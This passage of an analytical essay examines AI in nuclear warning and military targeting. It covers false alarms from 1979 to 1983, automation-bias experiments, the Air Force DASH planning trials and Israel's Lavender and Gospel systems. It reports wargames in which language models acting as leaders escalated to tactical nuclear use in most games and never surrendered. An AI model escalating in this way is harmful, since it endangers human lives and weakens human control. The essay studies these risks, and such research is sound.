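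The real system performed worse than these error rates imply. In their October 1980 report, Hart and Goldwater counted four alarms since the start of 1979 that were serious enough for a threat assessment conference, about one every five months. Only one involved actual missiles, fired in Soviet submarine training. With serious alarms that frequent and the same one-in-a-million chance of attack, the chance that a serious alarm signaled a real attack would be about one in 6,000.

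The result also depends heavily on how likely an attack was before the alarm. Suppose that in a severe crisis the daily chance rises to one in 1,000. A single alarm from the same equipment would then mean about a 91% chance of attack. A leader who mistakenly believes the risk is that high will reach the same figure. According to the National Security Archive, the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that the 1979 and 1980 alarms might have had worse consequences if they had coincided with serious political tension or a Soviet missile test. September 1983 was a time of such tension. Soviet forces had just shot down a South Korean airliner, and Soviet leaders feared that a planned NATO exercise was cover for an invasion.

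### What AI sensing changes

Software that combines satellite images, radio traffic and troop movements might detect preparations for an attack hours or days before a launch. That would give people far more time than the officers of 1980 had. AI could also learn to filter out natural causes of false alarms, as Soviet engineers did with reflected sunlight after 1983. But preparations are more ambiguous than a launch. Launchers leave their bases for exercises as well as for war, and no developer has data from a real nuclear attack to train or test a system on.

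Merging data can also hide how many sources there are. Suppose a satellite photographs missile launchers leaving a base. One program identifies them, a second uses that result to raise its estimate of the enemy's readiness, and a language model summarises both for the duty officer as two signs of an attack. The officer thinks the situation fits the second row of the table, but it fits the third, because both signs come from one photograph. In 1979 three command posts saw the same attack on their screens, but all three displays came from the same test software. An outdated record can spread through linked databases in the same way, which matters for the 2026 strike on the school in Minab.

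Within months of the June 1980 alarms, SAC changed its instructions so that in most conditions the duty officer had to compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors. An AI system would need to allow the same comparison by showing which original observations support each conclusion and keeping at least one sensor's output out of the merged picture. Otherwise, as Podvig points out, an officer who calls headquarters to check a strange display may learn nothing, because headquarters doesn't know how the software produced it either.

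AI may also change how the other side behaves. Many nuclear states put missiles on trucks or submarines so that an enemy cannot find and destroy them all. Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers, and an attacker has a 90% chance of finding and destroying each one, independently of the others. On average, ten launchers would survive, and the chance that none would survive is about one in 38,000. If better tracking raises the attacker's chance to 99% for each launcher, on average one would survive, and the chance that none would survive is about 37%.

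A government that believes it is in the second situation has reason to launch early, spread its launchers out, or let junior commanders fire without waiting for orders. Each of these leaves people less time or less authority to stop a mistake. The tracking doesn't have to work to create this pressure. Geist and Lohn (2018), in the RAND study *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, argued that what an adversary believes about AI may matter as much as what it can do. Decoys, tunnels and bad weather might defeat the tracking, but the country being tracked can't see how often it fails.

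### Language models in crisis games

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared 214 national security experts with language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models chose actions in place of a team of human players. They broadly agreed with the experts but differed on particular actions, could be more aggressive, and changed their choices when the researchers altered the scenario. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

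When the models had to simulate a discussion before choosing, the simulated players agreed with one another far too readily. This matters for advice as well as decisions, because a president who consults five copies of one model gets something closer to one opinion than five, just as five screens showing the same NORAD data amount to one warning.

Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers and chose their actions without needing human approval. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the 21 games, and no model chose to surrender. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but much more willing to escalate when it had a deadline.

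Payne's twenty-one games were played between models that have since been superseded, and they can't show how often a real crisis would turn nuclear. The weapons were simulated, so using them had no real consequences, and no government has announced plans to let a language model launch a real one. The results are more useful as a warning about advice. A model that escalates under a deadline when it makes the decisions may also favour escalation when it drafts options for a president with six minutes left. The president would then be choosing from options the model had already narrowed. Testing this would require games in which models advise human decision-makers.

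### Promises that a human will decide

In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. A month later, the US Congress included a statement of policy in its annual defence act that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action. A bill introduced in 2023 would have gone further by barring spending on any system able to launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it.

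These commitments cover ordering and carrying out a launch, but the failures of 1979, 1980 and 1983 happened earlier, in the information people received. A government could keep every commitment and still give its president an AI-generated picture of an attack that nobody in the room could check.

In November 2025, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions, for a resolution on the risks of using AI in nuclear command, control and communications. The full Assembly adopted it the next month. The United States and Russia, the two countries with the most nuclear weapons, voted against it. Assembly resolutions don't bind states, so their opposition limits the resolution's practical effect.

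The United States and China have since discussed a broader commitment. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions made with AI.

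Bessent described the agreement in more than one way, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, then that the technology should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The first version would cover a strike on a single truck, while the others might cover only a large attack or the decision to go to war.

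China's account is different again. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported in *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026) that Xi called on both countries to prevent AI risks and keep AI under human control at all times. It presented this as Xi's own appeal and mentioned no agreement on military decisions. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) described the two leaders as taking different positions that day.

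No published text records an agreement on military decisions. In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen (2026) noted that neither side had explained how such an agreement would work. The 2024 statement is narrower but firmer, because both governments put the same commitment in writing. Even a clearly written agreement would leave open whether anyone could verify compliance.

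### What a human decision requires in a few minutes

Gates estimated that a president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. In 1979, officials took almost six minutes to establish that there was no attack. With seven minutes' warning of a submarine-launched missile, that would have left about one minute for the decision. On 3 June 1980, NORAD gave its first "all clear" three minutes after the alarm, but its formal "no" took 29 minutes, almost the whole flight time of a missile from the Soviet Union. In *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*, an account of another false alarm, Odom recalled wondering how to use "the remaining four or five minutes" before a missile launched off Oregon would hit.

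A president can't investigate a warning in that time, so designers have to decide beforehand which sensors stay separate, and commanders have to practise rejecting false warnings as well as responding to real ones. The people briefing the president need to be able to say, in a sentence or two, which independent systems show an attack and which should but don't. They also need explicit permission to say they don't trust the display. It would help if precautions were easy to reverse, unlike the launch of a ballistic missile. SAC, for example, could tell its crews to turn off their engines.

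Most of all, the president needs to be able to wait. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who studied nuclear command, argued that American safeguards weakened in the late 1970s, when war plans began to include launching missiles before incoming ones landed. Some critics of that option want land-based missiles taken off high alert. Opponents of this can reply that an enemy might be tempted to strike if it thought it could destroy those missiles on the ground. Hart and Goldwater also warned that submarine-launched missiles could quickly destroy many of the sensors and command posts that a response depended on. The case for waiting is therefore strongest for a country whose submarines and communications would survive the first attack.

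Automation can sometimes make it easier for leaders to wait before launching nuclear weapons. In the 1980s the Soviet Union developed Perimeter, a semi-automatic system that could let a few officers in a bunker order retaliation if nuclear weapons had exploded and the officers had lost contact with the leadership. A leader who trusted such a system would have less reason to launch on an uncertain warning, because retaliation would no longer depend on the leader's survival. But it also left the decision to those officers, who would have no one else to consult and would depend on the system for evidence that their government had been destroyed.

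## Experiments on how people use machine advice about targets

Researchers can measure how often people accept bad advice from a machine by planting wrong advice in an experiment and counting how many people follow it. They can't learn this rate from accidents and false alarms.

### One trial of the aircraft experiment

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; published in a journal in 2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States.

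In each trial, a participant sees a picture of an aircraft and decides whether it belongs to her own country's military or an adversary's. A guide shows how the two sides' aircraft differ in three features: the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. In an easier round she has ten seconds and a partly obscured picture, while in a harder one she has seven seconds and one of the features is completely hidden.

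Suppose she answers "friendly" and then reads that a member of her team has identified the plane as an enemy. The team member is either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and has either "undergone extensive testing and training" for these conditions or is still being tested and trained. The screen reminds her of her first answer, and she can keep it or change it.

Participants did five untimed practice rounds with immediate feedback, then ten real rounds, with the five easier ones first. They received no advice in about one real round in nine, and their first answer stood. In the rest, the researchers decided at random whether the advice would be right, so the "extensively tested" advisers were wrong about half the time, as often as the others.

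People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. They did so more often in the harder rounds and less often if they had done well during practice. They also switched more often when the adviser had been tested extensively, although for AI advisers the difference was less than two percentage points. Among well-tested advisers, they were most willing to follow a human, but among those still in testing, they preferred the AI.

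Horowitz and Kahn focused mainly on what people already knew about AI, which they measured with an index combining quiz answers, exposure to the subject and practical experience. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people at the bottom of the index, rose to 25% further up, and fell to 16% at the top. They see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

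The top of that curve is uncertain because only 25 of the 9,016 participants got both quiz questions completely right. Switching also isn't always an error, since someone who guessed wrong and then received correct advice should switch. The curve therefore shows how willing people were to listen to an AI, but not how often they listened when they shouldn't have.

### The same test at West Point

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains US Army officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To look for automation bias, they used only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the picture against the guide.

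| | Cadets | Comparable civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to follow wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch when the advice was right | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of following advice, given that it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row comes from a regression, a statistical model that adjusts for differences between the groups in age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI. Its figures are about twice those in the second row, mainly because it counts only the rounds in which the advice was wrong. The 3.9% in the second row is a share of all the rounds, including the roughly half in which the advice was right. Twenty errors in about 258 rounds with wrong advice is 8%, and 143 in about 796 is 18%.

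The higher figures would be more useful to a commander because they estimate how likely staff are to go along with software when it is wrong. The cadets did so about one time in 12. That estimate is imprecise because it is based on only 20 errors, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 4.4% to 12.1%. The civilians' interval, from 15.0% to 21.3%, doesn't overlap with it.

The figures for rejecting correct advice are harder to trust. Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups were much more prone to algorithm aversion than to automation bias. But they counted every failure to switch as a rejection, and their totals are too large to include only rounds in which the adviser disagreed with the participant. The 236 cadets each played five easier rounds, and AI advice was given in four rounds out of nine, so about 524 of the easier rounds would have had AI advice. Kahn and colleagues counted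 516. The 44.4% therefore very probably includes cadets who said "friendly", heard the AI say "friendly" and kept their answer.

A rough correction is possible if we assume that the cadets' first answers were as accurate in the easier real rounds as in practice, where they got 77% right. In 100 rounds with correct advice, they would already have agreed with it in 77 and disagreed in 23. They switched in about 11, which leaves about 12 real rejections, whereas the published coding would give 89. In 100 rounds with wrong advice, the AI would have contradicted a correct first answer in 77, and the cadets switched in about eight. On this assumption, they accepted roughly half the corrections they needed and a tenth of the wrong advice that contradicted a correct answer, which is better than the 44.4% figure implies.

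The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested than when it was described as still in testing (8.5% versus 4.6%). Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference. The civilians responded almost identically to all the descriptions. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response as a sign of good judgement. It would be in a real headquarters if the claims about testing were true, but in the experiment those claims gave no information about how accurate the advice was. An officer who defers to a "tested" system needs to know whether anyone tested it in conditions like those she faces.

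### Does the training explain the difference?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education, including West Point's teaching about AI, helps officers use AI appropriately, though they acknowledge that they can't prove it. The groups did differ, but several other things could explain the difference.

The civilians answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common and students had seen them make mistakes. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the three-year gap accounts for some of the cadets' greater experience with AI. They reply that identifying the aircraft requires no knowledge of technology and that the average person still knows little about AI. That is a reasonable defence for the general public, but their comparison group was young people who had been to university.

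The cadets were also better at the task, which would have made it much easier for them to recognize bad advice and resist it. The civilians got 52% of their practice rounds right, barely better than guessing. The regression adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds are a crude measure of skill. West Point also selects its students, and fewer than half of those invited took part, for a small amount of course credit.

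In the regression, the AI background index, which measures knowledge and experience of AI, made no significant difference to how often people in this sample followed wrong advice. This is some evidence against the simplest version of the training argument, that knowing about AI protects people. The index didn't capture whatever protected the cadets. A stronger test would train a randomly chosen half of a class and then give everyone some wrong advice.

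It is also uncertain how much of the result would carry over to war. No lives depended on the answers, and higher stakes might make officers more careful or might narrow their attention, as seems to have happened aboard the Vincennes. The survey had ten rounds and gave no feedback in the real ones, so participants could not build up trust in an adviser over months of correct recommendations. It therefore could not reproduce the trust that Patriot crews had in their software. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people make more automation bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

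The task is also narrow. Wood and colleagues argue that criticisms of one kind of military AI don't always apply to another, and reassuring results may not carry over either. A cadet could check the shape of a wing against a guide, but an analyst judging whether a building is still a barracks may have no comparable reference.

### Problems the machine doesn't flag

The aircraft experiment covered only errors of commission, because participants who received no advice couldn't revise their answers. Errors of omission also matter in targeting, since staff may rely on software for warnings as well as suggestions. Before the Minab strike, staff reportedly expected software to flag stale data.

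Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both kinds of error in an experiment published in 1999. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details. Eighty students flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes each. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, watched four gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed certain points on a map. Half also had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do.

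The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events across the flights and gave wrong instructions for another six. Skitka and her colleagues had told the students that the aid could fail in both ways but that the gauges and other instruments were always accurate. A student who checked the instruments would therefore have had no reason to make either error.

The students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (about 41%), while those without it missed 0.18 (about 3%). The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them. Only one student followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

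The aid announced 94% of events, but the students estimated on average that it announced only about 81%. Even though they underestimated its reliability, they stopped watching for the events it missed. Telling users that a system makes mistakes, or even convincing them of it, may therefore do little to keep them watching.

The aid nonetheless improved the students' overall scores, from about 84 correct responses out of 100 to 89. They got about 11 more right on the 88 events where it worked properly and about six fewer on the 12 where it failed. By these figures, the aid did more good than harm only if a mistake on one of those 12 events was less than about 1.8 times as serious as a mistake on one of the others. In targeting, some mistakes can be far more serious than others. A system that finds more vehicles but makes staff less likely to notice a school could raise the average score and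 still do more harm.

Students in a simulator are not trained operators, but Alberdi (2009) argues that even an experienced operator may miss a target on a radar screen if the computer fails to highlight it, though he would have found it without help. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested professional pilots in simulated flights, and some afterwards "remembered" seeing signals that would have supported the computer but had not been there. An investigator who relies on operators' recollections could conclude that they checked when they hadn't, which is one more reason to record what the screens showed.

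More recent medical research shows a similar mixture of gains and new errors. In a 2023 study of 40 clinicians reading knee scans, summarised in BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*, AI raised diagnostic accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%. The researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to automation bias, so to improve further, the clinicians would have needed to get better at noticing when the AI was wrong.

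### What serving officers say they trust

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 experiment with officers attending the Army and Naval War Colleges, who are more senior than cadets and closer to running a headquarters. Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College used a conjoint design, in which respondents judge hypothetical systems whose features the researcher varies at random. By comparing the answers, he could estimate how much each feature raised or lowered the officers' trust.

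The officers trusted AI more for strategic decisions when its purpose was non-lethal, when it was precise, and when a human kept some control. They also weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against the mission's chance of success. International oversight increased their trust, which suggests that outside supervision could also help the adoption of military AI, at least if it resembles what the officers had in mind.

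Lushenko argues that these results contradict claims that service members defer to machines uncritically. The results do show that officers distinguish between systems when asked to. But he surveyed their attitudes to hypothetical systems, and none of them had to accept or reject a recommendation that might be wrong. Skitka's students were also sceptical of their aid but relied on it anyway. The survey therefore can't establish how the same officers would behave late at night with 40 targets to approve.

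Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warned that officers may endorse systems they don't trust, and called this a serious problem. His later article suggests one way this could happen. Leaders set norms that shape what their subordinates do, and people sometimes trust a machine because they see others using it. A junior officer with doubts may follow a recommendation because everyone else in the room does. The aircraft experiment would not have detected this, because each person answered alone.

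Too little trust also causes problems. In its account of Lushenko's research, Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* gives the example of slower targeting approval, which can affect the outcome of a war.

### The Air Force's planning trials

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three trials in Las Vegas in which software proposed actions and plans for simulated battles. It called them Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Software companies and a team of military programmers built the tools within days or weeks, and the Air Force compared the results with those of staff working without the tools.

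| Trial | What the software proposed | Speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April | Possible actions against a target or other object | Average decision time with the tools fell seven-fold | Errors "on par" with human error |
| DASH 2, August | The best weapon for each target | Ten options in about eight seconds; staff took about 16 minutes for three | Accuracy "on par" with staff, but some options would not have worked |
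| DASH 3, September | Full courses of action | Under a minute; staff took about 19 minutes | 97% workable from the best tool; 48% from staff |

The speed is not in much doubt, but the quality figures are less certain. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that staff in the first trial worked through one scenario without help and then a similar one with the tools, so some of their improvement could have come from practice. Having half the staff use the tools first would have separated the effect of practice from the effect of the tools.

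*Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (Henley, 2025), the official report on the second trial, states that the software was as accurate as people. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), however, Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, said that the software's plans weren't necessarily all viable and that the mistakes were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. Both accounts can be true, because if staff under pressure also produce a lot of unworkable plans, software can match their accuracy and still be wrong quite often.

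Henley reports the 97% and 48% from the third trial in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. These figures compare the best of several tools with typical human performance, so part of the gap comes from selecting the best tool. Colonel John Ohlund, whose team ran the trial, gave other caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately given people unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. Participants had to absorb about 20 pages of documents beforehand, and many forgot or misremembered them. The company behind the best tool had reformatted the spreadsheets and translated the written material so that its software could use them. None of the tools was ready for operational use.

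The result still has some value despite these conditions, because real staff are often tired, stressed and short of background knowledge, and software that stores every missile's range would help them. But data about a real enemy won't arrive in tidy spreadsheets, and the simulation did not fully include weather, which caused the kind of mistake Claude described from the second trial.

The Air Force also assessed its own trials. An assessment team compared the two phases of the first trial, and the Air Force Research Laboratory's 711th Human Performance Wing collected data in the second. For the third, Henley gives the percentages but doesn't say who decided which plans were workable or whether they knew which ones a machine had written. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* describes a follow-up in which the operators using the tools were also the expert evaluators,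 and the developers sat directly behind them. This arrangement helps developers improve software quickly, but it is a poor way to measure how good the software is. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, which covers another trial in the series, gives no figures for speed or workable plans.

The Army had used a more careful method years before. *Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations* (2016) describes a test of CADET, an earlier planning program, on five scenarios taken from Army exercises. The researchers put its plans and the human ones into the same visual style and assigned them at random to nine judges, mostly colonels and lieutenant colonels. The judges gave both about the same marks, though CADET's plans had taken about 20 minutes and the human plans about 16 person-hours.

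Faster planning also leaves more to check. In the second DASH trial, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. A person reading 6,000 solutions in an hour would have 0.6 seconds for each. Henley mentions a tool whose recommendations were 70% valid before a possible correction, and at that rate 1,800 of the 6,000 would be invalid. In practice, staff would look only at the few solutions the software ranked highest for each problem. None of the published DASH results show how often people caught a bad plan before choosing it.

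### Which safeguards have measured benefits

The best-supported safeguard is to design systems that encourage users to think critically about a recommendation and verify it independently. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found such designs the most effective. Kahn and colleagues describe their own study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, so the support for this safeguard comes from civilian work.

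In the aircraft experiment, Horowitz and Kahn had all participants commit to an answer before seeing any advice. This may have protected them, but no comparison group saw the advice first, so the size of any effect is unknown. Skitka's students could check their instruments whenever they liked, but many didn't, so allowing people to check is evidently much less effective than requiring it.

Showing people how confident a system is, or how well it has been tested, changes their behaviour, as it did with the cadets. But a confidence label helps only if advice marked "high confidence" is right more often than advice marked "low confidence", and in the aircraft experiment it wasn't. Before adding such labels to targeting software, an armed force would need to compare past confidence ratings with what the targets turned out to be.

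None of these experiments shows whether a compulsory delay helps. Participants in the aircraft experiment switched more often in the seven-second rounds than in the ten-second ones, but the seven-second rounds also had a hidden feature and always came later. To find out, researchers would have to vary only the delay. A pause probably helps mainly when people can use it, for example to open a second image or call another unit.

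The way software presents its evidence can help too. BrainFacts describes research on hiring in which people used AI advice better when they saw ratings on several factors instead of one overall score. But Kahn and colleagues report that overly simple or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. For a target file, these findings suggest showing the dated image and the intercepted call rather than a single score or a page of machine-written reasoning.

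Reminding people that they are responsible has done little to improve how they use machine advice. In the hiring research, stressing that users would make the final decision did not help. Mosier and colleagues found that making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect on it. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. Naming one accountable person for each engagement, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose, could still help investigators afterwards, but these results give little reason to expect that it would make that person check more carefully beforehand.

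## Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems in Gaza

The Israeli military has relied heavily on AI systems to find targets in Gaza since Hamas-led fighters killed about 1,200 people in Israel and abducted 240 on 7 October 2023. Only the military has the records that would show how often its officers accepted wrong advice from these systems, so outsiders have to work mainly from the testimony of anonymous intelligence officers and the military's replies to it.

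Debates about that testimony often mix three questions: whether the software identified people correctly, whether the officers reviewing its output had the time and information to disagree, and whether the rules permitted civilian deaths even when the identification was correct.

### What the two systems do

Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes places and equipment to attack, such as buildings, tunnels and rocket launchers. *Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), a Washington Post investigation reprinted by the NZ Herald, describes how it works. Soldiers use it to search "the pool", a store of intercepted messages, satellite images and other intelligence, with the help of hundreds of predictive algorithms. One algorithm searched thousands of satellite photographs for a fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging for buried rockets. A former officer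 said such tools did a week's work in 30 minutes. An analyst vets the recommendations, and a senior officer adds those that pass to a "target bank".

Lavender gives almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. The journalist Yuval Abraham first described it in +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. Developers trained the software on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and it looks for similar characteristics among most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. Dwoskin's sources said that a person's score could rise if they shared a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often changed address and phone number, or appeared in Hamas files.

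Aviv Kohavi, the military's chief of staff until 2023, said that analysts used to produce 50 new targets in Gaza a year, and that the machine generated 100 a day. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, cites the military's figure of 15,000 targets attacked in the first 35 days of the war, or about 430 a day. At Kohavi's rate, the machine would have produced only 3,500 in that time. The rate may have risen since, and many targets could also have come from the existing bank or from troops on the ground, so the number of strikes doesn't show how much the software contributed. RUSI, a British defence think tank, doubted early on in *Israel’s Targeting AI* that Gospel was as sophisticated or autonomous as reports suggested.

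### From a phone to an air strike

Suppose a Hamas fighter gives his old phone to his brother, a schoolteacher. A senior officer whom +972 Magazine calls B. said that handovers like this caused most of Lavender's mistakes. The table uses invented scores to show how the teacher would move through the process that the magazine's sources described for junior targets early in the war.

| Step | What the software does | What people do |
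|---|---|---|
| Score | Rates the phone's user 85 out of 100 because of the fighter's old contacts | Officers have set the threshold for a target, here 80 |
| Identity check | Nothing further | An analyst hears a man's voice on the phone and approves |
| Location | Links him to a family home and sends an alert when he enters it; one such program was called "Where's Daddy?" | An officer adds him to the tracking list, then marks the house for bombing |
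| Weapon | No reported role | Officers pick an unguided bomb, saving costlier guided ones for senior targets |
| Civilian harm | Estimates how many people are in the building | Staff compare the estimate with the permitted number |
| Strike | No reported role | Aircrew drop the bomb |

People are involved at every step, so this is not an autonomous weapon. But only the identity check tests who the teacher is, and a man's voice could belong to either him or his brother. Everyone after that assumes he is a fighter, so they could each do their job correctly and still kill him and his family.

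Low-level personnel also made some of the decisions. One source told +972 Magazine that they had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system in a day, without consulting anyone, because the number of attacks had fallen.

### How accurate was the score?

According to +972 Magazine's sources, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred by hand and found that Lavender had correctly identified about 90% of them. The military then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. If the sample's error rate held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 were wrongly marked.

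Even if the sources reported the test correctly, 3,700 is a rough figure. A sample of 400 with 10% errors would be consistent with about 2,600 to 4,800 errors in a list of 37,000. A bigger problem is that the list kept changing. B. said that 37,000 was the peak, that the number depended on where officers set the threshold, and that on days without enough targets they attacked people with lower scores. Suppose the sample came from a list of 20,000, of whom 2,000 were wrongly marked. If officers then lowered the threshold and added 17,000 people, 30% of them wrongly marked, the longer list would contain 7,100 errors, or 19%, and the 90% result would no longer apply.

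The staff who checked the sample counted an identification as correct if the person was affiliated with Hamas, which ran Gaza's government as well as an armed wing. A source who had worked with Lavender's developers said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and the developers used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. If the staff did the same, they could have counted a civil defence worker as a correct identification. The military's own statement of the law is narrower than Hamas affiliation, covering members of an organised armed group and people who take a direct part in hostilities.

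The military did not attack everyone on the list, so 3,700 is also not an estimate of how many people died by mistake. The sources disagree about how long the mass bombing of junior suspects lasted. One said it ended after the first week or two, about when others said officers received approval to rely on Lavender automatically.

Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools that the Israeli military was using in Gaza and concluded that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. This conclusion is a reason to doubt the tools' scores, but an outsider could not calculate an error rate without the test sample, the definition of a militant and the thresholds in force on each day. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* makes the broader point that nobody can fully test the reported claims unless the military gives outsiders access to its systems.

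Later disclosures haven't filled this gap. Ynetnews' *How IDF's Unit 8200 leverages AI to enhance targeted strikes, locate hostages* summarises a New York Times report, based on interviews with nine American and Israeli security officials, that Israel had used AI to list potential targets. The summary gives no error rate for these lists. South Africa's genocide case against Israel in The Hague has raised the question of whether software made crucial bombing decisions. Neither the court nor the military appears to have published Lavender's scores or test results.

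### Could the reviewer disagree?

B. spent about 20 seconds checking the identity of each junior target and did dozens a day. A man's voice was enough for a target to pass. The military assumed that its enemies' armed wings contained no women, so a woman's voice meant the software had probably made a mistake.

Checking 37,000 people for 20 seconds each takes 740,000 seconds, or about 206 hours. Dwoskin reports much longer vetting times for recommendations from Gospel and Lavender, from three minutes to five hours. The table shows what each of these times would mean for 100 analysts sharing a list of 37,000 people.

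| Time per person | Total | Work for each analyst |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | About 2 hours |
| 3 minutes | 1,850 hours | 18.5 hours |
| 5 hours | 185,000 hours | 1,850 hours, or about 154 twelve-hour shifts |

A thorough review of the whole list would therefore have taken months. The military could have used a shorter list, found more analysts or accepted less thorough reviews. Dwoskin's sources said that about 300 soldiers worked in the targeting centre around the clock, so adding analysts alone would not have solved the problem quickly.

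The 20-second check could catch a phone that a fighter had given to his wife, but not a man who shared a fighter's name, a police officer whose calls resembled a militant's, or a phone that a fighter had given to his brother. If a fifth of the 3,700 wrongly marked people were women, a perfect check would remove all 740 women and leave 2,960 wrongly marked men. To find those men, an analyst would have to compare the voice on the phone with older recordings, look at when the phone's pattern of use changed, or find a second source. That takes longer than 20 seconds, and the analyst would also need access to the material and permission to reject the target.

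B. described having "zero added value as a human". Automation bias seems an incomplete explanation, because the officers in +972 Magazine's account knew the reported error rate and their superiors had decided to accept it. One source said that mistakes "were treated statistically". Training these officers to be more sceptical would have made little difference while they had orders to treat the output almost as a command.

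Some officers defended this approach. B. trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another argued that there isn't time in war to investigate every junior militant. Angry, exhausted people may well make more mistakes than software, but nobody has published the error rate of officers working without Lavender, so the 10% has no baseline.

The military rejects much of this account. In a statement The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed militants it may attack. It denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and said its directives require analysts to verify independently that each target is lawful. Wood and colleagues note that Israel has also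 compared the system to a glorified Excel sheet.

Both sides accept that Lavender exists and plays a part in targeting. UPI (2024) reported that a military spokesman defended its use in gathering and analysing information about alleged Hamas targets. The military's denial that it uses AI to predict who is a militant is harder to accept. +972 Magazine obtained a recording of a 2023 lecture in which the head of an Israeli military AI centre described a system that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. The officer said that staff ranked the results and set a threshold, and that people made the final decisions. The lecture didn't name Lavender, but it described the same kind of prediction.

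B.'s account and the statement about directives could both be true, because a commander under pressure can tell staff to skip the independent verification that a directive requires. The statement does not include review times or the number of rejected targets, which would show how staff applied the directive in October 2023.

Dwoskin's reporting partly supports B.'s account. Before the war, analysts had to confirm a target with at least two independent sources, and a senior officer and a military lawyer had to validate it. Two people said that Lavender's predictions had required two pieces of intelligence from human sources, and that this requirement was cut to one at the start of the war. One soldier said that poorly trained troops sometimes attacked people without corroborating the prediction. Another person said that at times troops only had to confirm that the target was male. Some soldiers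 also used facial recognition to match people in their homes with photographs of Hamas members. The matches seemed accurate, but a correct match could not show that someone was still an active member.

An analyst could open the data behind a prediction, but reports to senior commanders did not indicate whether a finding came from an algorithm or a person. A former official doubted that even the people writing the reports always knew. A commander who wanted to question Lavender's output more closely would first have had to find out which targets came from it.

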